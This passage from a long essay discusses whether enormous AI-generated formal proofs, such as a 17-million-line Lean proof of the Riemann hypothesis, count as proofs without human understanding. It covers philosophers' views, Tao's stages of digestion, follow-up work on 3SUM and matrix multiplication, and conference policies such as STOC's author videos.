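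Thurston, however, was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, not writing about unreadable proofs. They had criticized speculative mathematics and used his geometrization theorem, on the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces, as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote him often forget this. He was defending a proof that he understood thoroughly but that his critics thought he had not fully written out. Alpöge's proof has the opposite problem. Thurston even called formalization a "very worthwhile project" and expected it to simplify and clarify mathematics.

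Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston was a mathematician of extraordinary power and should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. *As Thurston Says* (Hanna and Larvor, 2020) contrasts his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital technology and describe a very different practice. Thurston's main example of expert judgement was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts had quickly come to believe on the strength of its main ideas. They were right about the theorem, but that version of the proof had a serious gap they had not noticed. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it in 1994.

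### Knowing why

Caraiani's case, as Vesti reports it, is close to Thurston's: mathematicians build structures, and they need to know why as well as what.

The ideals in OpenAI's unit distance proof are a structure of this kind. Ernst Kummer invented an early version of them in the 1840s and used them to prove many cases of Fermat's Last Theorem. If someone had just told him that the theorem was true, he would have had the answer without the ideals, and OpenAI's model would have needed another way to disprove Erdős's conjecture. This is good evidence that searching for reasons is worthwhile, but it does not show that an answer is worthless until someone finds the reasons.

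A small theorem about calculators illustrates what it means to know why a theorem is true. The keypad has 7, 8, 9 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 1, 2, 3 at the bottom. Reading the three digits of any row, column or diagonal in either direction, and then reading them back, always gives a multiple of 37. The bottom row, for example, gives 123321.

There are only sixteen such numbers, so one can prove the theorem by checking them all:

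| Line | Read one way | Read the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 789987 = 37 × 21351 | 987789 = 37 × 26697 |
| Middle row | 456654 = 37 × 12342 | 654456 = 37 × 17688 |
| Bottom row | 123321 = 37 × 3333 | 321123 = 37 × 8679 |
| Left column | 741147 = 37 × 20031 | 147741 = 37 × 3993 |
| Middle column | 852258 = 37 × 23034 | 258852 = 37 × 6996 |
| Right column | 963369 = 37 × 26037 | 369963 = 37 × 9999 |
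| Falling diagonal | 753357 = 37 × 20361 | 357753 = 37 × 9669 |
| Rising diagonal | 951159 = 37 × 25707 | 159951 = 37 × 4323 |

The table leaves no doubt that the theorem is true, but it looks like a run of sixteen coincidences. In 1987 Eric Nummela published a proof with an idea in it. The three digits on any line are evenly spaced, so we can call them a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

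> 111111a + 12210d = 1221 × (91a + 10d)

and 1221 is 33 × 37.

Now we can see that the digits need only be evenly spaced, wherever they are on the keypad. For example, 1, 3 and 5 are not in a line, but 135531 is 37 × 3663. The digits 1, 2 and 4 are not evenly spaced, and 124421 leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 37. The 37 comes from 1221, which is 11 × 111, because 111 is 3 × 37. In base eight the numerals 11 and 111 stand for 9 and 73, so the same argument gives a theorem about 73.

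Philosophers disagree about what makes the second proof explanatory. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that changing the property changes the theorem in a predictable way, as changing the base does here. Philip Kitcher held that explanations unify many facts under one pattern of argument. Marc Lange, who uses the calculator example himself, thinks we ask for an explanation when a result has a striking feature, such as sixteen numbers sharing a factor. In his view, a proof explains the result if it derives that feature from a similar one in the setup. All three would choose Nummela's proof over the table, but philosophers disagree about harder cases, and they have argued for years about whether proofs by mathematical induction explain anything.

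Mathematicians tend to assume that an explanation exists. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, describes this attitude in a June 2026 essay for Boston Review. He uses what Tim Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Harris thinks numerical evidence for the Riemann hypothesis was already as good as a proof for any commercial purpose, but mathematicians wanted a proof because they wanted to know the reason.

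The Riemann proof contains ideas, unlike the table of sixteen divisions, but nobody can yet explain how its central idea works. AI models have also found arguments more like Nummela's. Physics World mentions Paul Erdős's notion of "Proofs from The Book", which are especially compact and elegant, when describing the short proof about primitive sets that Liam Price got from ChatGPT. The case for understanding is therefore an objection to proofs that don't provide it, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

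### Reasoning, understanding and the price of a theorem

According to Harris, AI companies want machines that reason, and they value mathematics as the purest form of reasoning. He thinks their idea of reasoning leaves out understanding. His example is an argument circulating among mathematicians: people said AI could never solve Go, and it did; Go is a game and so is mathematics, so AI will solve mathematics too. Harris rewrites this in symbols, with M for mathematics, and remarks that M could just as well stand for "monkey" or "Manitoba". A computer could tell from the symbols alone, without knowing what Go is, that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises don't include the claim that what is true of one game is true of all.

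Proof checkers work like this, which makes them very good at rejecting mistakes. But Harris writes that they do not "make us wiser". He takes the phrase from the mathematician Yuri Manin, who said that a good proof makes us wiser.

Harris admits that understanding is hard to define. On one account he mentions, it is the ability to reconstruct the plan behind a proof, and on another it is having abilities that let a person reason successfully. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that research on software can help. In the 1980s he studied transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained code. An experienced programmer might look at ten lines and recognize that they sort a list, and a number theorist might recognize a familiar manoeuvre in a page of formulas. If understanding is something like this, it comes in degrees and researchers can test for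 it. The degrees matter for the Riemann proof because specialists already recognize two of its three parts.

Until recently, mathematicians seldom had to choose between theorems and understanding. In *AI is turning math into a science* (2026), the science writer Elise Cutts describes them as used to being both telescope and astronomer. David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, believes that the real products of mathematics are concepts and the ability to think with them. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he explains that mathematicians came to reward theorems instead because these products are hard to measure. This worked because a person could rarely settle a big conjecture without a new concept, so a solution was good evidence of one.

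Bessis gives his own work as an example. He made his name by solving the K(π,1) conjecture for a class of symmetry groups. But he thinks his best contribution was a pair of definitions, one of which made the solution possible. They appeared in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. He also quotes, with exasperation, G. H. Hardy's view that exposition is "work for second-rate minds".

On this view, AI breaks the link between theorem and concept. Early in 2026 the company Math Inc produced a Lean version, about 200,000 lines long, of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Bessis complains that it offered nothing others could readily build on. He predicts that formal mathematics will split into a readable layer, such as Mathlib, and an unreadable one that he calls "Mathslop". *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) similarly argues that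 machines now produce what was always the residue of mathematical work, and that the economics of the field had rewarded this residue as if it were the product long before anyone trained a model.

In April, Bessis imagined a company announcing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later, though he did not expect exactly that to happen. The actual proof came after seven months and was more than eight times as long. His theory explains better than most why mathematicians could accept the result and still feel that something had gone wrong. He grants that unreadable proofs may have "significant residual value". He would happily see people spend billions on solving equations for fusion reactors even if nobody understood the solution for a century, but he would not say the same about the Riemann hypothesis.

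### Tymoczko and Rav

Philosophers discussed these questions long before AI could prove theorems. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, formalizable and surveyable. A surveyable proof is one that a person can take in and check as a whole, and nobody could survey the computer's part of the four colour proof. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was, in words quoted by Harris, "changing the sense of the underlying concept of 'proof'". He thought running the program was more like an experiment, so mathematicians now knew a theorem partly from experience.

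Paul Teller replied the following year that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the means of checking it. People survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but it is still a proof if they have another reliable way to check it. Teller's reply is stronger now. The Riemann proof meets Tymoczko's other two conditions more fully than the four colour proof did in 1979, since it is already formal and several independent checkers have accepted it.

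In 1999, Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could say at once whether any mathematical statement was true. It would fulfil a formalist's dream but, he thought, ruin mathematics. His example was Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The oracle would give only a one-word answer, whereas trying to prove the conjecture led Viggo Brun and others to develop modern sieve methods, which number theorists now use on many other problems about primes. Rav compared theorems to the stops in a bus network and proofs to the roads that carry passengers between them.

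Rav's argument works well against an oracle but less well against a Lean file, because the oracle's answer contains no method, while Alpöge's 17 million lines contain one, however hard it is to extract. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, February 2026) summarizes Rav's case as also depending on the belief that new ideas seldom arise in a formal setting and that automated provers cannot have ideas at all. By November, Claude had proposed the chain of theta lifts that Alpöge expected to astonish mathematicians.

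### De Toffoli and Duede on the Riemann proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede apply these concerns directly to Alpöge's result. The argument in their article runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it. In principle, a person can check it alone.
2. It can do this only if people can grasp its ideas and pass them on, so a proof must be intelligible and shareable.
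3. A proof should also give people insight into why the theorem is true.
4. The Lean file does none of this. People who believe the theorem because of it are relying on computers and on those who ran them.
5. So the file is not a proof in the sense that matters to mathematicians, and the triumph is empty.

It matters whether the third premise is part of a definition or describes an ideal. In its introduction to the article, the magazine promises "a radical new definition" of proof. De Toffoli and Duede write more cautiously in the article that AI formalizations might lead mathematicians to articulate "a new ideal".

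The premise is too strong as a definition. The table of sixteen divisions gives no insight into why 37 keeps appearing, but anyone can check it, and it would be strange to deny that it proves the theorem. The premise is plausible as an ideal, and most mathematicians would probably accept it as one. But the Lean file, like the table, can fall short of that ideal and still be a proof.

The remaining claim is that a proof must free people from trusting others. Here the Lean file differs from the table, because nobody can go through it unaided and anyone who believes the theorem relies on a machine. Still, a sceptic can rerun the check, so this is not quite the same as taking somebody's word. Tymoczko's description fits best, since mathematicians now believe the Riemann hypothesis partly on the results of something like an experiment, though an unusually reliable one. De Toffoli and Duede rightly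 warn that formal proofs are "no panacea for error", but human readers miss errors too.

Weatherall and Wolfson also dispute the usual explanation of why informal proofs work, which is that people could in principle turn them into formal ones. If formal proof makes ordinary proofs trustworthy, the Lean file should be the most trustworthy of all. They think the explanation is backwards, because logicians designed formal systems to reproduce arguments that mathematicians already found convincing, so a formal proof's authority comes from human reasoning. This is a good point about where Lean's rules come from, but it gives no reason to distrust the rules when a computer applies them billions of times.

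Weatherall and Wolfson's conclusion avoids the quarrel over the word "proof" and argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for what they call epistemic value, meaning a proof's ability to do what mathematicians want proofs to do. Alfred Kempe's mistaken proof of the four colour theorem supports the claim that correctness is not necessary. Percy Heawood used its method of swapping two colours along a chain of neighbouring countries to prove that five colours are enough. On whether correctness is sufficient, Weatherall and Wolfson hold that producing correct proofs is "not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics". That goes too far in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, because hundreds of theorems stopped depending on an unproved assumption on the day of the announcement.

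De Toffoli and Duede's argument therefore shows that the Riemann proof lacks something mathematicians have good reason to want, but not that the hypothesis is still unproved. Stepan Nesterov suggests calling such results "merely correct", which would mark the same difference, though "merely" understates the value of a proof that other mathematicians could use immediately.

### Long proofs by people

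The classification of finite simple groups may be a problem for the view that a proof has to be intelligible, since no single person had checked all of it when mathematicians began to use it. De Toffoli and Duede anticipate part of this objection. They accept that mathematicians often have to trust one another outside their own specialities, and say only that a person could "in principle" go back and check.

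A person could in principle check the Lean file, since each step is tiny and the rules are public, but reading the 62-gigabyte export at ten characters a second without a break would take about two centuries. Kenny Easwaran has proposed a related condition called transferability, under which a relevant expert must be able to become convinced just by considering each step of a proof. The Lean file meets either condition only if the reader is allowed more than a human lifetime. If the limit is what one person can check in a career, the file fails, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups may fail too.

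A better reply is that understanding can belong to a group. Different specialists understood different parts of the classification, and each could explain a part to the others. In November, nobody could do this for the hardest part of the Riemann proof. This version of the requirement gives the results De Toffoli and Duede want, but it makes the difference between the two proofs depend on what people know at a given time.

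A further difficulty comes from De Toffoli's earlier work, in which she argued that an argument with no obvious errors, which she calls a simil-proof, can justify belief even if it later turns out to be fallacious. If so, Kempe's readers in the 1880s could have been justified in believing the four colour theorem because of a faulty proof they could follow. It would be odd if they had a better reason for their belief than people now have for believing the Riemann hypothesis.

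### Understood by whom, and when

The mathematician Frank Bonsall objected to the computer's part in the four colour proof, saying that the essential element of a proof was "our own personal understanding". Taken literally, this would leave every mathematician without a proof of most of the theorems in their own papers. András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), objects to making personal understanding the goal of research. He wants mathematicians to enlarge the public stock of knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. This goal keeps the most attractive part of Thurston's essay without requiring everyone to understand everything.

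Thurston himself thought one should always ask who understands what, and when. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his geometrization proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. The reverse was true of other parts. How intelligible the proof was therefore depended on what the audience already knew.

AI proofs may be hard to read partly because mathematicians are not used to them. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* with Euclid's own, based on which earlier results each proof cites. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human ones, and they were more likely to differ from Euclid's when the proposition needed a more complex proof. The pattern held across models and prompts. Readers could learn a consistent style, although Euclid's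 proofs are far shorter and simpler than 17 million lines of number theory.

People can also come to understand a proof or stop understanding it. Thurston watched people lose their understanding of foliations while the published theorems stayed the same. If a proof counted only while people understood it, those theorems could eventually have become unproved, which nobody believes.

De Toffoli and Duede could avoid this by requiring only that people be able to understand a proof, even if nobody does yet. But then it would be too early to say that the Riemann proof fails, because a number theorist could still write a readable account of Alpöge's argument, which would show that people could have understood it all along. De Toffoli and Duede might answer that the readable account is the proof and that the Lean file was only where somebody found it. They would then date the proof of the Riemann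 hypothesis to the day that account appears, while the Lean and Mathlib communities would still date it to November 2026.

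## The view that understanding can follow, and the evidence so far

Terence Tao gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, four months before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof. In the written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he warned that mathematicians might soon have a major result with a verified proof that nobody understood well enough to explain. He thinks they should regard such a proof as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". He wants them to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for the work that comes afterwards, which he calls digestion.

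Someone who takes this view can accept that the Riemann hypothesis is settled and still agree with Thurston that mathematicians want more than the answer. But the view depends on the prediction that people will come to understand proofs they cannot yet follow. By early December there were enough AI proofs to start testing that prediction.

### Tao's five stages

Tao examines the flaws in the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. Pursued alone, this goal would reward false proofs, and every mathematician with a public email address already receives supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So someone has to verify each proof after it is generated. AI and proof checkers have made both generating and verifying proofs much faster.

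The next stage is exposition, which means writing the proof so that other mathematicians can follow it. Tao calls AI's record here "decidedly mixed". The spelling and grammar are nearly perfect, but the models tend to dwell on trivial steps, hurry through the new ones and leave out how the result relates to earlier work. They can do better, as in a test called First Proof, where specialists graded AI solutions to ten new research problems for both correctness and writing. The test used models available in May, and for seven of the problems, at least one of four systems produced a solution that needed no more than minor revisions.

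Tao also thinks a proof can be too polished. When people write about a step they found hard, they often add an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so the reader knows to slow down. He includes a page from a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, covered in notes Tao made as a frustrated young man. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and later sought them out.

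The fourth stage is acceptance, when other mathematicians absorb the result and use it in their own work. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but much of the work falls to editors and referees, who are unpaid and get little credit. Tao would let software filter out incoherent submissions, but he does not believe it can replace human referees.

In the last stage, canonicalization, the result enters textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". For example, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and eleven years later David Hilbert published a much shorter proof. Tao considers this stage the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest to speed up with AI. He adds that AI models got their mathematical ability by learning from the textbooks and theories that this stage produced.

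If mathematicians can't keep up at the later stages, unverified proofs, unexplained theorems and unread papers will pile up. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". OpenAI's October release was an extreme case, since the company released solutions to hundreds of problems in one day and left most of the later stages to mathematicians.

### From Lean back to prose

François Charton, an AI engineer at Axiom Math, is optimistic for a more technical reason. In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), he argues that AI can turn an informal proof into Lean and could also turn a Lean proof back into a sketch, a set of lemmas or ordinary prose that a mathematician can work with.

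This is easy for the proof about even numbers. A translator can turn the last line of the Lean code into "take c = a + b, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b)", which is nearly the whole prose version. The proof is so short that readers can see for themselves how to generalize it.

For a file as long as the Riemann proof, the translator would have to decide what to leave out. Lean records which theorems each proof uses, so software can remove the proofs and map how the statements depend on one another. If everything after a statement relies on it and on nothing earlier, that statement is a good candidate for a main lemma. A language model could then write each lemma in ordinary notation and sketch how it follows from the ones before.

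The Riemann proof has 175,187 files. If a model summarized them in groups of 50, and then summarized the summaries in groups of 50, it would produce about 70 passages, which a person could read in a day. Even if each passage had a 99% chance of being right, there would be about an even chance that at least one was wrong. The kernel cannot catch such a mistake because it checks only the code. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) cites researchers who argue that formal and informal versions of a proof may not correspond.

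The method also depends on the code having good lemmas to translate. Aryal found that in many of OpenAI's Lean projects, the lemmas made the proofs longer instead of shorter. If the code has no separate statement of the central idea, the translator has to discover the idea, which is much harder. A map of the code also can't recover the reasons for choosing one approach over another, or the attempts that failed.

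Shortening the proof in Lean first is safer, because the kernel can check the shorter version. Luke Sernau and his colleagues did this with the Riemann proof, and McBurnett notes that their readable edition comes with a guide. But readers of the written accounts of the proof's hardest part must still take some steps on trust. Charton's idea is plausible for proofs of moderate length, but nobody has yet used it to make a proof of this size fully understandable.

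### Shorter proofs of 3SUM

The best evidence for Tao's view comes from computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The method students learn takes about n² steps, and after decades of work researchers had made it only slightly faster. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps by the usual methods. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

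On 5 October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 1%, even ignoring overheads, but it refutes the assumption. Claude had discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it before the result was announced.

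The central step multiplies two thin matrices, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. The product has N² entries, but the problem requires only N²/√D of them. Computing these one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and computing the whole product takes about N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063, which is less than one step per entry of the product. It starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and omits the operations that affect only entries the problem doesn't require.

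Alman and Vassilevska Williams needed about 18 pages to explain this step. Karingula and Lovett soon cut the explanation to seven, with the help of swarms of AI agents. On 17 November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) explained a different algorithm for 3SUM in about five pages, including everything the earlier versions had left to other papers.

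Their main idea is easy to see in binary. The number 5 is 0101 and 10 is 1010, so they have no 1s in the same position. Adding them involves no carrying, and the sum, 1111, has a 1 wherever either number does. For such pairs, a question about sums becomes a question about fitting sets together, for which computer scientists already had a simple method. Most pairs share a 1, as 5 and 3 do, so the algorithm scrambles the numbers at random many times to make it likely that the right pair fits together at least once.

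Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open whether the search for larger groups of numbers that add up to zero could be sped up. Chan and colleagues used the simpler method to do this for groups of every odd size. Six weeks after the announcement, people had gone from checking an AI's algorithm to extending it. Chan and colleagues also found an AI-generated solution online that appeared to use the same idea. It had passed Lean, but nobody had written an explanation, so few people could have learned the idea from it.

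### Matrix multiplication explained five ways

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, measures how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger. The school method takes about n³ steps for n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks of a large matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Reaching an exponent of 9/4 this way with 16-by-16 matrices would require a scheme with 512 multiplications instead of the usual 4,096.

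OpenAI's October proof that ω is at most 9/4 contained no such scheme. According to Xie, the 13-page proof relies on an abstract theory that shows the exponent is possible without giving a usable matrix size. The same month, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave explicit schemes with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, credits Rafael Pass with an independent proof, which may be the one in *Polynomial Packings*.

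Others explained the result in different ways. On 27 October, Shpilka (2026) also turned the proof into an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the proof from the complex numbers to every field and showed that its ingredients could not produce a better exponent. That limit is consistent with OpenAI's later proof that 9/4 is exactly right. On 9 November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof by avoiding part of the abstract theory in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*.

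*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) makes it possible to see where 9/4 comes from. Take two polynomials with p coefficients each. Their product has 2p − 1 coefficients, and one can find them with 2p − 1 multiplications. Let ν measure how much matrix multiplication one can extract from this calculation. The paper proves a lower limit for ν and derives an upper limit from the definition of ω:

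> p^(4/3) ≤ ν ≤ (2p − 1)^(3/ω)

If 3/ω were smaller than 4/3, the right-hand side would eventually fall below the left-hand side as p increased. So 3/ω is at least 4/3, and so ω is at most 9/4. Proving the lower limit takes more work, but a reader can now say which part of the argument determines the exponent. Buzzard could not yet say anything similar about the Riemann proof in November.

### The record so far

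The table lists some of the most prominent AI results of 2026. A dash means that no published figure is known.

| Result | Announced | Length | In Lean? | First account by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive sets | 13 April | Under a page | Not at first | By May, in a paper that generalizes the idea |
| Unit distances | 20 May | A few pages in the human version | From 28 May | 20 May, in the companion paper |
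| Jacobian conjecture | 20 July | 216 characters | Yes | 21 July, in Tao's explanation |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | 5 October | About 18 pages for the main step | Yes | 5 October, with the announcement |
| Matrix multiplication, upper limit of 9/4 | 6 October | 13 pages | Yes | By 27 October, in expositions and new proofs |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 6 October | 475 Lean files, plus a manuscript | Yes | None known; AI-written exposition by 18 October |
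| Hodge conjecture, CM case | 6 October | About 3,900 lines of TeX | No | None known; AI-assisted outline in October |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | – | Yes, but OpenAI's covers a weaker theorem | None known by 28 November |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Early November | – | Yes | November; experts went through the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean | Yes | 1 December, in a lecture |
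| Matrix multiplication, lower limit of 9/4 | 24 November | 111 pages | Partly | None known by 5 December |

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain yes-or-no questions. Scott Aaronson, who proposed it with Andris Ambainis, reported in November that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

The dates for unit distances and 3SUM make people look faster than they were, because OpenAI and Anthropic had shown specialists the proofs in advance. The table is also not a random sample, since its famous problems attract more readers than most of the 372 that OpenAI claimed progress on in October. And two months is too short a time to fairly call the Unique Games proof a failure of understanding. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, about 70 pages long, in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians did not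 complete detailed accounts of it until 2006.

Still, people are clearly taking longer to understand some proofs than others. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. The hypothesis is that the time this takes must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it, and Anthropic's algorithm appears in its paper *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The preprint site that hosts the paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated and describes human understanding of it as "some parts".

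Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that a month later, three academics recruited by OpenAI were running the only organized human review. Anthropic's AI models had written its Lean proof, and AI models had also compared that proof with the printed version. A reader who worked through the printed version would therefore rely on AI's judgement that it matched the proof that Lean's kernel had accepted.

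### What makes a proof quick to understand

Checking a proof in Lean seems to make little difference to whether people come to understand it. People understood the unit distance proof before anyone had formalized it, while the Unique Games proof had a Lean version from the start and nobody is known to have explained it yet. A successful check may even delay understanding, because nobody then has to read the proof to find out whether the theorem is true.

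Length matters more. The quick cases in the table run from a single formula to about 20 pages, apart from the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, whose length is not known. But Doğan and colleagues and the others who explained the 9/4 proof also had familiar material to work with, including a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s. Alman and Vassilevska Williams were even better prepared, because they had already tried and failed to adapt other matrix multiplication algorithms the way Claude adapted Coppersmith's. They knew what the approach was for and only had to learn why it worked this time.

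Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, so she was as well prepared as anyone to read its proof. But the proof uses a code, a systematic way of adding redundancy to data, that is unlike the two specialists normally use. In messages that Aaronson published the day after the release, she called it "some alien craziness". She complained that the manuscript cites earlier work without explaining how it gets round known impossibility results, and said nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra for two of the main claims, it had to assemble them from different parts of the paper.

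Careful writing probably helps too. Experts took less than two weeks to understand the October manuscript on the zeta function, which a person had edited. Number theorists may have given it special attention because of its subject, so the editing may not fully explain the speed. Still, editing more papers would take companies little work compared with the time it would save readers.

AI has also written some of the explanations. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who runs a blog with Bill Gasarch, asked Claude for a better version of the Unique Games paper and got one. Gasarch wonders why OpenAI didn't do the same. AI also drafted most of the written accounts of the Riemann proof. An AI-written explanation can help a person understand a proof, as a good textbook can, but its existence does not show that anyone has understood it. The last column of the table therefore includes only accounts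 by people, some of whom probably had help from AI.

Gasarch expects people to eventually read and understand the October proofs, correct them where necessary, and produce enlightening versions, though he says each of these will take time.

Meanwhile, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement related to P ≠ NP about computers that may only add and multiply. The next day, Aaronson (2026) told his readers what the theorem says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Explaining why it is true will take longer, though having two proofs to compare may help readers.

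People can also find things that the companies have missed. The 111-page paper on matrix multiplication contains a major result about a simpler problem, deciding whether all the items in a list are different. The result shows that the size of any circuit for this problem must grow faster than the length of the list, and it is the first lower limit of its kind for such problems. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI had noticed the result, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out within eleven days of the paper's release.

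### Making authors show that they understand

Tao suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a result should not be published unless its authors can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. This is a sensible rule for journals and conferences. It would do harm if it also governed whether proofs are released at all, because outsiders could explain and improve the 9/4 proof only after OpenAI had made it public.

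STOC, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has adopted something close to Tao's rule for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now use AI to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The committee fears that these people will give talks and then be unable to answer basic questions.

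No author may appear on more than five submissions, and each paper is public and names its authors. Everyone, including reviewers, may use language models, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose any substantial use and every listed author to be human. For each paper, an author must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the problem, the context and the main ideas.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be visible and forbid AI-generated presentations. If the authors send no video, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. But they don't have to watch the video, and they cannot ask questions during it. An author could rehearse a script written by AI, though speaking for 25 minutes about something one does not understand is harder than submitting a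 paper about it.

The limit of five papers has not kept submissions down. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years. The committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely for 2027, and STOC's public list has 1,665. If the 99 committee members divided up the talks so that each was watched once, every member would have about seven hours of video to watch, and reading the papers takes far longer. Submissions to other conferences have risen too. ITCS, a smaller conference in the same field, received 66% more than the year before. AI may not explain the whole increase, but Tao's worry about unpaid referees already looks justified.

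Hiring committees have more time to question people. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) recommends a statement by a group of theory faculty. The group proposes that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands those works. One method is a chalk talk, in which the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard and answers questions. This is a better test than a video because an interviewer can ask what happens without a particular assumption.

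The limit on papers may be new to Americans, but Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European institutions and funding agencies already judge candidates on a few chosen papers. The limit gives young researchers a reason to spend a year understanding one result instead of publishing ten. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, wanted employers to go further and state in that autumn's job advertisements which kinds of work they would reward. Students choosing what to work on need to know this before they apply.

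### How to tell whether people are catching up

The fairest test would follow a fixed set of AI proofs, such as those in the October release, and record when a person first published a full account of each. At one a week, mathematicians would need about seven years to explain the 372 families, and they would fall behind if the companies released new ones faster than that. Nobody appears to be keeping such a record. The preprint site's labels for human understanding could become one, if authors apply them honestly and update them.

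Other signs of understanding are easier to see. Proofs should get shorter as people understand them, as the 3SUM proof did. People should also use a proof's methods to prove new theorems. That is stronger evidence than a citation, since Broe and Jiang could cite OpenAI's Hodge result without using any of its argument. The strongest evidence would be a course in which students learn a proof and can adapt it to a problem that no AI has solved for them.

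It would be a bad sign if researchers kept relying on Lean for the same hard steps when they explained proofs, or if they built new proofs on results that nobody had explained. OpenAI's manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem already builds on other manuscripts in this way. Mathematicians might also leave a field because AI had solved its best-known problems, much as Thurston saw them leave foliations, and fewer people would then remain to explain the proofs.

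STOC will tell authors its decisions on 1 February 2027. If the committee also reports how many papers it rejected because of a poor talk, that number will be one of the first measurements of how often authors cannot explain their own results.

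## Who gets credit for an AI proof, and who owns it

Peel listed unclear ownership of ideas among the worries that AI proofs had raised. News reports often do not distinguish between scholarly credit, legal ownership and prize money, though different people decide each. Mathematicians give credit when they cite a result or hire the person who found it. Legislators and courts decide who owns the text of a proof, and the organisation that offers a prize decides who gets the money. Mathematicians credit Grigori Perelman with proving the Poincaré conjecture, although he refused the million-dollar prize and nobody owns the theorem.

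### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

> ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f
>
> ∇ · u = 0

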